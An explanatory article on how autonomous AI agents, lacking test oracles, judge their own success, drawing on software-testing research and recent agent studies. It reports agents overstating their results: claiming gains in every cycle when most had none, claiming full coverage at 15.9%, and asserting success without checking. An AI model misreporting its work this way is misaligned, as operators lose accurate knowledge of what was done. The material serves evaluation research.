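# Autonomous agents that cannot check their own success in open-ended tasks

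## What a success oracle is and what it means to lack one

An AI agent is a language model that, as the software developer Simon Willison put it in September 2025, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". It reads the results from its tools and continues until it or its operator ends the run. Ending the run well is difficult because it requires a way to decide whether the agent has reached the goal. Software testers call this an oracle, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces to a 1978 paper by William Howden. For an agent, a success oracle is any means of deciding whether a finished piece of work is correct or meets its goal.

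When an operator asks an agent to make a program's failing test pass, the agent can edit the code and rerun the test until it passes. The assignment as worded is then complete, and anyone can confirm this by running the test again. Success is harder to check when the operator asks whether the program is secure. The agent can read the code, run scanners and try attacks for as long as its budget lasts. A successful attack shows that the program is insecure, but if none works, the agent has learned only that its own attempts failed. Its tool results after twenty hours may look just like those after two. Security is a claim about what nobody can do, so establishing it would require someone to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

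### Where an oracle acts

During a run, an oracle decides whether the agent's loop continues. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a framework for long coding runs in which a completion evaluator returns a verdict of "continue", "complete" or "blocked". The run stops when the verdict is "complete" or "blocked", or when it reaches a hard limit on attempts, time or resources. Because the framework keeps the verdict separate from the limits, an operator can tell whether an agent finished or ran out of budget. The evaluator may rely on the agent's completion claim (its own statement that the task is done), on a separate assessment of the run, or on both. For coding sessions lasting several hours, Anthropic similarly used separate agents to plan, write the code and evaluate it.

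After the run, someone grades the agent's work, often with a check that the agent never sees. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated user, a reward function compares the final state of a database with the state that a reference solution would have produced. It also checks whether the agent's messages to the user contain certain strings. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, observes that people treat such a function as the definition of success and therefore do not test it.

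During training, the oracle's verdict becomes the reward, which shifts the model towards whatever the oracle accepts. For coding agents, the verdict comes from a test suite, which *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes as a proxy for the true objective. The effect of a wrong acceptance depends on where the oracle is used: during a run it ends the work too soon, during grading it inflates the score, and during training it rewards failed work, so the model produces more of it.

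### Weyuker's non-testable programs

The lack of a usable oracle troubled programmers long before language models. The standard treatment of the problem is the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), which calls a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if determining the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Cem Kaner's essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* quotes her remark that "it is unusual for … an oracle to be pragmatically attainable or even to exist". Weyuker distinguished three kinds of case, all of which occur in the work people give to agents.

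Some programs are written to find an answer that the tester doesn't already know. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) gives the example of machine learning algorithms, which people design to discover new knowledge and whose output they cannot predict. The answer to the question about security is also unknown in advance, and the same is true of much research. An agent that has to find out whether a new training method beats the old one has no correct conclusion to compare its own with.

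An agent may still be able to check an answer that it doesn't know in advance. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) treated the search for a proof in formal logic as an apparently extreme case of a well-structured problem, because a mechanical proof checker can test any candidate. That checker is an excellent oracle for an agent searching for such a proof.

Other programs produce more output than anyone can check. An agent that returns a rewritten code base or three hundred suspected vulnerabilities does too. An agent that acts on a live system also changes that system, and a full check would have to cover those changes. Kaner, following the tester Doug Hoffman, points out that fully checking even a program that adds two numbers would require the tester to specify the contents of the stack, the memory and the disk, and anything the program sent to the printer. The file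 describing one Hewlett-Packard printer's diagnostics has 8,506 lines and 176 commands, and each diagnostic command changes the state of the machine that the next one examines.

A tester can also misunderstand what the right output would be, so the check runs but compares the work with the wrong thing. This can happen when an operator writes an agent's tests from a mistaken idea of the requirement, or when an agent misreads the task and then writes its own tests. In the second case, the tests will probably contain the same misreading, and the work will pass them.

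### Four conditions that look alike

Saying that an agent "has no way to check its work" can describe four different situations, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes no oracle exists. For example, no procedure can determine whether a large program is free of every vulnerability, including kinds nobody has thought of yet, however much is spent on checking. The operator can instead ask a narrower question or settle for a substitute, such as the output of a second, independently written program.

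More often an oracle exists but takes too much computation or labor to use. Simon's example was chess. The best move is well defined in principle, but finding it takes more computation than any machine can do, so chess programs maximize an approximate evaluation instead. For most software, this impractical oracle is a person, and Barr and colleagues treat reducing the "human oracle cost" as its own branch of research. A security engineer could work through the agent's three hundred reports, if somebody paid for the weeks it might take. Weyuker's definition covers both this case and the absence of any oracle, and the two may well feel the same to a tester on a deadline. They differ because an impractical oracle can become practical. Simon noted that how definite a problem is depends on the power of the techniques available for solving it, so a check that is out of reach one year can become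 routine later.

An oracle can also be practical to run but weak, meaning that it sometimes accepts failed work or rejects good work. Kaner's essay gives an example of each. A test that checks only for the answer 4 will pass a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2. A test that requires a network printer to produce a page within a minute will fail a printer that is working correctly but is busy with a long document from another computer.

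Both mistakes are easier to make when judging agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent may answer the same query in different, equally acceptable ways, so a check that accepts only one expected answer will reject the others. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) stresses that an oracle's evidence must correspond to the run it is assessing. An oracle may also pass failed work if it reads only the agent's account of the run, even if it judges that account correctly.

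Weyuker's definition does not cover the remaining condition, in which a good oracle exists but the agent cannot reach it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) deliberately creates this condition. An agent works on a page to raise conversions, the number of visitors who take the action the page is meant to prompt. A user simulator counts the conversions and records them in a store the agent cannot access. The agent may write that it raised conversions, but the count depends only on the page it deployed. Benchmark designers use hidden tests for a similar reason, because an agent that could read the tests could fit its work to them.

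To count how often an agent misjudges its own success, a researcher needs an oracle that the agent lacks. Measured failure rates therefore come largely from tasks with a known answer, and applying them to tasks without one is an extrapolation.

### The error rates of a weak oracle

Barr and colleagues define an oracle's mistakes by comparison with "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. They concede that nobody can know the ground truth except in trivial cases. G(a) means that the ground truth accepts a piece of work a, and D(a) means that the oracle in use accepts it. The oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that everything it accepts is good. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it accepts everything good. A false accept (failed work that the oracle accepts) violates soundness, and a false reject (good work that it rejects) violates completeness.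 They write that, in general, no oracle can have both properties.

Suppose an operator has 200 finished runs, of which 50 are good, and puts them all through a weak oracle. The counts are invented.

| | Good work | Failed work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle accepts | 45 | 15 (false accepts) | 60 |
| Oracle rejects | 5 (false rejects) | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of good work that the oracle accepts, 45 of 50 or 90%. Specificity is the share of failed work that it rejects, 135 of 150 or 90%. Precision is the share of accepted work that is good, 45 of 60 or 75%. Precision is lower because it also depends on the mix of incoming work, and most of the work in this batch had failed. In the testing literature, a detected fault usually counts as the positive result, so sensitivity there is what this table calls specificity.

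Chen's audit of τ-bench gives a serious real example. The reward function runs the reference solution in the same database the agent used to work out the expected state, and it does not restore the earlier state afterwards. The benchmark's own scores are sound because its runner uses the verdict the function returns, which is correct. But Chen's test software scored each episode separately after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution's state, and the software credited it to the agent.

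The database check originally passed 4,194 of 4,320 episodes. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions against a clean database, 2,883 passed. If the replay is right, at least 1,311 of the original passes were false accepts, so the faulty check's precision was 69% or less. It rejected only 126 episodes, against 1,437 true failures, so its specificity was below 9%. The overall success rate dropped from 94.3% to 65.5%. Chen also found that the correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.

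### What makes a task open-ended

A task is open-ended if the boundary of completion is not given in advance. This wording comes from *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026), which calls such tasks "open-world" and splits the missing boundary into the denominator (the total number of things to find) and the quality standard (what counts as an acceptable result). The agent has to work out both while doing the task, whereas in a closed task it receives them at the start. Researchers who study continual learning use "open-ended" differently. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) applies the term only to environments in which an agent must keep acquiring information to keep improving its performance.

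The instruction "find all the vulnerabilities in this program" is a hard case for the definition. The task is open-ended, even though every item on the agent's list can have a good oracle, since somebody can run the attack and see whether it works. One further discovery would show that the list was incomplete, but no number of fruitless searches can confirm that it is complete, so the agent can't tell what fraction of the vulnerabilities it has found. Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function, which need not return a verdict on every input. In this task, the oracle can return a verdict on each finding but not on completeness.

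Xie's earlier experiments, in which agents collected items from a government announcement archive and a historical publication collection, show how badly an agent can misjudge the total number of items to find. One agent working alone reported 100% coverage when it had found 15.9% of the items, because it assumed it had found everything that existed. Xie could calculate the 15.9% because an archive has a countable number of entries, even though the agent could not get that total itself. Nobody knows the total number of vulnerabilities in a large program, so an agent that made the same mistake there could go uncorrected.

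A small change of wording can give a task a clear endpoint. "Find a vulnerability" is complete once the agent has one working attack. But if the agent finds nothing, no observation can establish that there is nothing to find, so it still doesn't know when to give up.

A task with a good oracle can still be open-ended. In the web page experiment, the conversion count reliably shows whether one version of the page does better than another, but the task has no defined end point unless the operator sets a target.

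A task can also be open-ended for the agent even when the grader has fixed criteria. DeepResearch Bench II, a benchmark for agents that write research reports, grades each report against a detailed list of facts and inferences drawn from expert survey articles. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues that such criteria provisionally turn an open question into a set of checkable conditions, so a high score is a "local pass" within those conditions. A report can score well because it contains what the experts thought important, even if a different framing of the question would have been better.

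Simon thought that nearly all problems start out ill structured and become well structured only while somebody prepares them for a solver. The failing test is an example. Somebody first noticed that the program misbehaved, decided what it should do instead, and wrote a test for one instance of the correct behavior. "Make this test pass" is a closed task with an exact oracle, but the same test is a weak oracle for the underlying goal of a program that behaves properly.

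## What software testers use when no oracle exists

Testers who don't know the right output have to base their verdict on some other source of information. Barr and colleagues sorted the literature by that source. They collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and found 317 on specified oracles, 245 on derived oracles and 76 on implicit oracles. The other 56 dealt with cases where no automated oracle is available and a person has to judge the output.

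*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) shows the differences with a small function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The function should return true for years divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years, and 1900 is not.

### Where each kind of oracle gets its authority

A specified oracle checks a program's output against a description of what the program should do, ideally written in a formal language that a machine can evaluate. The description may cover the whole program or be a single assertion, which is a condition that the code checks as it runs. The assertion "if the function returns true, the year is divisible by 4" catches a leap-year function that returns true for 2023 but misses one that returns true for 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. A complete specification could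 expose any wrong output, provided that it describes what the user wants. Most software has no such specification. Where one exists, Barr and colleagues note, it leaves out detail and so may permit behavior that it should forbid, and somebody still has to translate its abstract terms into the program's concrete output.

A derived oracle compares a program with something that already exists, such as another program for the same job, an earlier version, a record of past runs or the documentation. The comparison can reveal an inconsistency, but usually doesn't show which of the two is wrong. It also cannot detect an error that both share.

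An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge that some behavior, such as a crash, deadlock or memory leak, is nearly always a fault. It needs no information about the program's purpose, so it suits fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program random inputs until something breaks. Security testers use crash detectors in this way. But an implicit oracle will pass a leap-year function that wrongly returns false for 2024, because the function runs without any of these faults.

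Testers turn to human judgment as a last resort. People can apply expectations that nobody wrote down, so they can catch errors that automated oracles miss. To save human testers time, researchers cut redundant tests or replace random strings with readable ones, which people judge faster and more accurately. People also make mistakes. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that a tool had inferred from a program's past runs.

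### Checking an answer that nobody knows

For programs that Weyuker called non-testable, Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle, a second program that a different team writes separately to do the same job, perhaps in a different language. Suppose one programmer implements the full leap-year rule and another checks only for divisibility by 4. Both programs return true for 2024, but they disagree about 1900, so at least one of them is wrong. Somebody has to consult the rule to find out which. If both programmers had forgotten the exception for century years, both programs would return true for 1900 and the comparison would miss the error.

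Differential testing makes the same comparison between systems that already exist, such as two compilers or two database engines. The tester does not have to write a second program and can compare the outputs on random inputs in bulk. Yu, Mang and colleagues (2023), in *Retromorphic Testing*, give the example of a program for the discrete Fourier transform, which converts a series of samples into frequencies. The programmer has typed a coefficient of −1 instead of −2. For the samples 1, 0, 1, 0 the correct result is 2, 0, 2, 0, but the faulty program's output begins 2, 1, 0. Running a second implementation on the same samples exposes the error. (The patched counterfactual in security also compares two versions of a program, but there the tester expects the results to differ.)

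Metamorphic testing needs only one program. A metamorphic relation is a rule that connects the outputs of two or more runs, such as sin(x) = sin(π − x). Suppose a program approximates sin(x) as x − x³/6, which is accurate only near zero. For x = 1 it returns 0.833, and for π − 1, about 2.142, it returns 0.505. The two results should be equal, so the tester can tell that the program is wrong without looking up the sine of 1.

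A wrong program can also satisfy the relation. One that returns twice the correct sine gives 1.683 for both inputs. A further relation, sin(3x) = 3 sin(x) − 4 sin³(x), exposes the doubling, but a program that always returns 0 satisfies both relations. The faulty Fourier program that Yu and colleagues describe also satisfies a relation that holds for the correct program. Adding 1 to the first sample should add 1 to every output, and it does in the faulty program because the mistyped coefficient doesn't affect how that sample enters the sum.

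The relations need not be numerical. Barr and colleagues describe search engine tests that check, for example, whether a search for pages containing either of two terms returns at least as many results as a search for one of the terms alone. They consider finding useful relations the method's biggest challenge, since someone usually has to work them out by hand from knowledge of the problem.

The most convenient derived oracle is the program's own previous version. A regression test records what the program does now and fails if a later change alters it. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) describes a "Regression Only Trap", in which these tests can't catch a fault already in the current code because they must pass on that code. If the leap-year function returns true for 1900, a regression test will record that answer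 as correct and fail when the function is repaired.

### The argument from agreement

Testers who compare two programs treat a match as evidence that the output is right. That inference depends on four premises:

1. Both programs implement the same specification, and it describes what the user wants.
2. Each program seldom fails.
3. Their failures are independent, so learning that one program failed on an input does not change the probability that the other did.
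4. If both fail on the same input, they usually return different wrong outputs.

If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. If instead the other program has a one-in-ten chance of failing whenever one fails, both fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Comparing their outputs will still catch most of these shared failures if wrong outputs usually differ. It will catch none of them on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers are always the same.

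Comparing versions therefore works mainly to the extent that they fail independently, and for years engineers assumed they did. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported that developers of safety-critical software used this assumption to justify running large numbers of tests without checking the outputs separately. In two earlier experiments, researchers counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could have missed any error that the versions shared.

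Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 output values with those of a reference program that they had tested heavily. Six versions never failed, and all the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs.

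At least two of the 27 versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), and the gap is far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Versions from different universities also failed together, which a common teacher cannot explain. The count is a direct test of independence, but it overstates how often a comparison would have passed a wrong answer, because it includes cases in which the versions returned different wrong values.

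The faults suggest why the failures coincided. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. One of their hypotheses is that testing tends to remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the subtle ones that many people make. If so, two programs that have passed a round of tests are more likely to share whatever faults remain.

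The experiment covered one short program written by mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate reliability as though the failures were independent, but they did not conclude that separate versions are useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

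*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students. Using the original specification, 23 models each wrote a program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the overlap. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

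Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority's answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, so redundancy helped despite the shared faults. The gain came largely from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group, but at the 95th percentile single programs failed 429 times and groups 419 times. Voting helps little when two of the three programs share a mistake.

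### When one model writes both the code and the tests

A coding agent often writes a program and then writes tests for it. The tests are supposed to serve as an oracle, but the model that writes them has just read its own code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters. They had five models solve Python tasks from three benchmarks and kept the wrong programs that failed no more than half of the benchmark's tests, because these errors are harder to catch. They then asked each model for new tests, both in the conversation that contained the faulty code and in a new one that contained only the task description.

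A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%. Models shown both the description and the code did hardly better than models shown only the code, which suggests that they took the code as their guide to correct behavior. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor writing more tests closed the gap. When prompted to check its own test suite, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 7,789 tests, which detected fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description.

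The percentages are low partly because the chosen faults were hard, and stronger models may do better in both setups. Even with a fresh start, though, three quarters of the faults went undetected. Hiding the code keeps a model from copying its mistake into the test, but the model can still misread the task in the same way twice.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) found a similar pattern by checking how often models' solutions passed the models' own tests. When a model supplied both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions scored up to 40% higher than on the benchmark's true tests. When the model supplied random inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, they scored at most 5% higher. The inputs also differed between the two conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outputs, but it suggests that wrong expected outputs were the main source of inflation. Failing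 the models' own tests was still informative, even where passing was not, because those tests caught some errors.

Two model-written specifications for the same task are slightly less likely to share an error if they are in different languages. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of such formal specifications. When both were wrong, two specifications in the same language had an identical error 25% of the time on one benchmark and 10% on another. For pairs in different languages, the rates were 22% and 6%. These figures bear on the fourth premise of the argument from agreement. Most pairs of wrong specifications differed, so a comparison would catch them, but it would miss the pairs with identical errors.

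### Why a test suite cannot be judged apart from its oracle

A test consists of an input and a way to judge the result, but people often measure only the input, commonly by coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, most test suites covered more than 95% of the lines, whether or not the model had seen the code, so coverage could not explain why some suites found more faults. Many tests triggered the faulty behavior but did not detect it, because the value they expected was also wrong.

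*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) showed that it may be impossible to say which of two test sets is better until someone specifies the oracle. Its example is a program that reads a number at each step and should output the number from the step before, starting with 0. The program stores the latest number in a variable but mistakenly doubles it first. The inputs are the 100 integers from −49 to 50.

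One test set contains all 100 single-step tests, and the other contains one randomly chosen two-step test. The table gives the probability that each set exposes the fault.

| Test set | Oracle reads only the output | Oracle also reads the stored variable |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 one-step tests | 0 | 1 |
| One random two-step test | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

If the oracle reads only the output, the hundred short tests can't expose the fault, because the doubled number doesn't reach the output until the second step. The single longer test exposes it unless the first input is 0. The hundred short tests become the better set when the oracle also reads the stored variable, because they are then certain to expose the fault. The comparison also depends on where the program doubles the number. If the doubling happened as the number left storage, the outputs would be the same, but reading the stored variable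 would no longer give the short tests any advantage.

Readers learn little from a claim such as "the agent's work passed 500 tests" unless they are told what those tests compared. Staats and colleagues suggest judging the tests and the oracle together, and point to mutation testing as a way to do so. In mutation testing, a tester makes small deliberate changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and counts how many altered versions the tests and oracle together catch.

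### Where model-written oracles get their authority

Language models now write many of the oracles that testers once had to write by hand. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 peer-reviewed studies of such oracles and found seven sources of authority that someone could cite to defend a verdict. The table applies each source to the claim that 1900 is not a leap year and gives the number of studies that rely primarily on that source.

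| Source of authority | What supports the verdict on 1900 | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written rule about centuries | 35 |
| Current implementation | What the code or its existing tests now give for 1900 | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | What the model learned in training about leap years | 17 |
| Human criteria | A person's judgment or instructions for this check | 7 |
| Reference program | The output of another implementation | 5 |
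| Earlier version | What the program returned before a change | 2 |
| Implicit signals | The program ran without crashing | 0 |

Six of the seven categories correspond to kinds of oracle in Barr and colleagues' survey. The seventh is the model's own knowledge, and nobody can settle a dispute about it by inspecting a document or running a program. Studies used it most often for ordinary software and for mobile apps, graphical interfaces and self-driving systems, where an executable specification is often unavailable. The review counted no studies that used implicit signals, partly because it excluded those in which a model only generated inputs and a crash indicated failure.

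Of the 83 studies, 42 needed no specification. Their oracles can therefore be used on ordinary code, which rarely has a specification, but 17 of the 42 treat the existing implementation as correct and so inherit its faults. Most of the specifications in the largest group were in plain language, such as comments and requirements, which a model can misread.

Mughal and Bilal distinguish the source of authority from the mechanism that produces the verdict. In 65 studies, the model wrote something, usually an assertion that ran with the program, and another mechanism checked it. In 16, the model judged the output itself. Neither arrangement determines how far to trust the result, because an assertion may encode a written requirement or the model's guess, and the two can look identical. Some recent systems have a model write several implementations and treat their majority answer as correct. The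 review classes these under reference programs, with the caveat that they are less independent than a program developed by someone else. The geometry mistake shared by the coding agents' programs supports that caution.

More studies reported false accepts than false rejections. Thirty-eight described assertions that were missing or too weak to catch faults, and 11 described assertions so strict that they rejected correct behavior. These are counts of studies that mention each problem, so they do not measure how often it occurs. Only 13 studies tested directly whether their oracle caught faults, using mutation testing to plant them, while 52 compared their oracle with one already known to be right.

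## Agents as judges of their own work

An agent without a usable oracle still has to decide when to stop, so it often judges its own work. Self-verification is a check that the agent itself designs or judges, using what it can see in its own run. For example, after issuing a refund that a customer requested, an agent may look up the account, see the refund listed and conclude that the job is done. The account record is good evidence, but this is still self-verification because the agent chose what to look up and decided what it meant.

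An agent handling a customer's refund for a company could say that it is 90% sure the refund went through. It can make this statement of confidence without checking anything. The company could also ask a second model to judge the transcript. This judge did not do the work, but it usually has no evidence beyond what the agent saw and wrote. For an external check, a separate program would compare the payment records with the refund the customer was due, whatever the agent had written.

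An agent's confidence is not a reliable measure of its success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared agents' estimates of success on coding tasks with the true success rates, which ranged from 22% to 35%. All the agents overestimated, both before and after the work. In one example, the estimate was 72% before any code existed and rose to 78% partway through. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had a supervising agent review data analyses and predict how often repeating them would lead to a more positive conclusion. Its predictions correlated with the actual frequencies at 0.34 when the data contained a real signal, but at only 0.18 when it did not.

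Agents sometimes express confidence without running a check they could have run. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research problems, one agent said its pipeline was in a "strong state" without comparing its average score of about 17 with the baseline's 3,395.

### Why checking should be easier than producing

The main argument for self-verification is that recognizing a good answer often takes less work than finding one. In a satisfiability (SAT) puzzle, the solver must set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible settings, but checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the formula. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between the two tasks is the amount of search.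 If an agent's work is also easier to check than to produce, a model that usually writes a wrong program might still recognize a right one.

Checking an answer has less of an advantage over producing one when both require the same knowledge. A model that does not know when a treaty was signed cannot tell whether a proposed date is right. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study that found no advantage for checking when the model Qwen-2 answered factual questions, although it attributes this to the model already knowing the facts well. It also cites cases in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

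The argument also depends on the checker having a standard to apply. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that the studies that found checking easier all compared a solution with a given standard. In an open-ended task, the agent also has to produce the standard, and it can leave things out without noticing. An agent that forgets keyboard navigation while making a website accessible will probably leave it off its checklist too. Models that wrote tests after writing faulty code made a similar mistake when they based the tests on that code.

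Even when an agent has a standard to check its work against, its check may be only a rough judgment of quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* observes that using such a judgment to choose the best of several drafts raises the expected quality of the result, but this does not guarantee that the chosen draft is correct. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems did not improve its self-verification to the same degree, whereas training it to verify its answers improved both abilities.

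### Self-correction in 2023 and since

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models can become less accurate when they revise their answers without outside feedback, a process called intrinsic self-correction. Several early studies had reported that models could repair their own errors. In the 2023 tests, each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. On grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, while GPT-3.5's hardly changed. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

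Earlier experiments showed gains because researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model never changed a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the commonsense questions rose to 89.7%. But this procedure would help even a model that guessed at random, because it allows another try after every wrong answer. Without the correct answers, the models could not identify which of their answers needed changing.

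Later models do better when they can test an answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) let five models revise their answers without feedback. On SAT puzzles, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% correct and changed no right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the same model corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. Across BBEH's sub-tasks, the average gain tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (correlation 0.65). This correlation is less reliable than the SAT result because other models rated how easy the answers were to verify.

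Whether a second pass helps also depends on how good the first one was. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. As Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows, revision changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

On the grade-school math problems, the small model Llama-3.1-8B first answered 17.4% correctly. It then corrected 35.0% of its errors and spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, for a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. With the same rates, a model that began with 90% right would lose about 14 points, and one that began with about 65% right would break even. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its errors and spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers, but it lost 1.1 points because 89% of its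 first answers had been right.

Zhang found that automatic revision had mixed results across 29 open-weight models, lowering accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions and in 10 of 28 on the math problems. The title of the 2023 paper is now too broad, but its explanation that revision fails when the model cannot judge which answers are wrong still fits.

### When the evidence lies outside the transcript

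The models in those experiments could see the whole problem. In the web page experiment from *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi hid the measure of success, the number of sign-ups, from the agent. The agent could edit the page and the sign-up steps that followed it. A formula determined how likely simulated users were to sign up, based on four properties: the number of steps, the length of the text, the size of the page, and whether it had a clear prompt to sign up. The simulator used the same users and the same random numbers in every cycle of a run, so a change could not look good or bad by luck.

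The agent did not know which properties counted or how much each one counted. It ran on a separate network from the simulator, and before each run Park and Choi confirmed that it could not fetch a secret string stored on the simulator's network.

In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator either deployed it or discarded it. Park and Choi kept the agent the same and compared three evaluators:

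- **Self-report.** The agent's own account decided. Since the agent always claimed an improvement, every change went through.
- **Judge.** A stronger model read the agent's summary, the full files, a comparison with the deployed version and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that made the page heavier.
- **External check.** The simulator's count decided, and only changes that raised it went through.

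Each of the three evaluators had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The average starting level was 33.3 sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups did not rise in 30 of them (56%). The counts below are derived from the published rates.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted without a gain | Real gains rejected | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
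| Self-report | 18 of 18 | 10 | 0 of 8 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 9 of 18 | 4 | 3 of 8 | 86.7 |
| External check | 8 of 18 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 |

The external check's rule guarantees its zeros, so only the other two rows are informative. In the first self-report run, the agent removed unnecessary steps and wrote a clearer page, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three cycles. It then added testimonials and similar touches and claimed an improvement each time, but these changes lowered sign-ups to 91.

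The judge was more discriminating but made mistakes. It approved a new header section with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23. It rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups, because it assessed them as having broken some links. The judge could measure the page's size and count its words, but nothing it read showed how users would respond.

Park and Choi then gave the same agent and judge a task with visible success criteria. The page had to meet five requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge had the full text, the comparison with the deployed page and its past verdicts, and it now made no errors. In an earlier version of this test, it had received shortened files, and 17% of the changes it accepted had achieved nothing. Under self-report, half of the accepted changes still achieved nothing,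 even though the agent could have checked them against the list.

This was a small pilot, with one agent model, one judge model and three runs for each evaluator, and the paper describes it as preliminary. The researchers chose the simulator's weights, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often a judge would be wrong about a real website, where results also arrive late and with noise. They also changed their definition of a mistaken acceptance. The definition in the registered draft covered only changes with exactly zero effect, and it gave all three evaluators an error rate of zero, because every unhelpful change accepted on the main task had lowered sign-ups. The second task also differed from the main one in more than visibility, since checking a list of five requirements is easier than judging persuasiveness.

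One of the judge's three mistaken rejections is also debatable. The agent had removed the email verification step, which added 7 sign-ups, and the judge objected that these would be unverified users. A site's owner might well agree with the judge. The external check counted sign-ups reliably, but their number was a weak measure of the page's value.

### Better judges or better evidence?

Park and Choi conclude that the evidence available to an evaluator matters more than the evaluator's quality. This is convincing for their main task, because even a perfect evaluator could not work out the simulator's weights from the files. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that judges can also fail when the transcript contains useful evidence.

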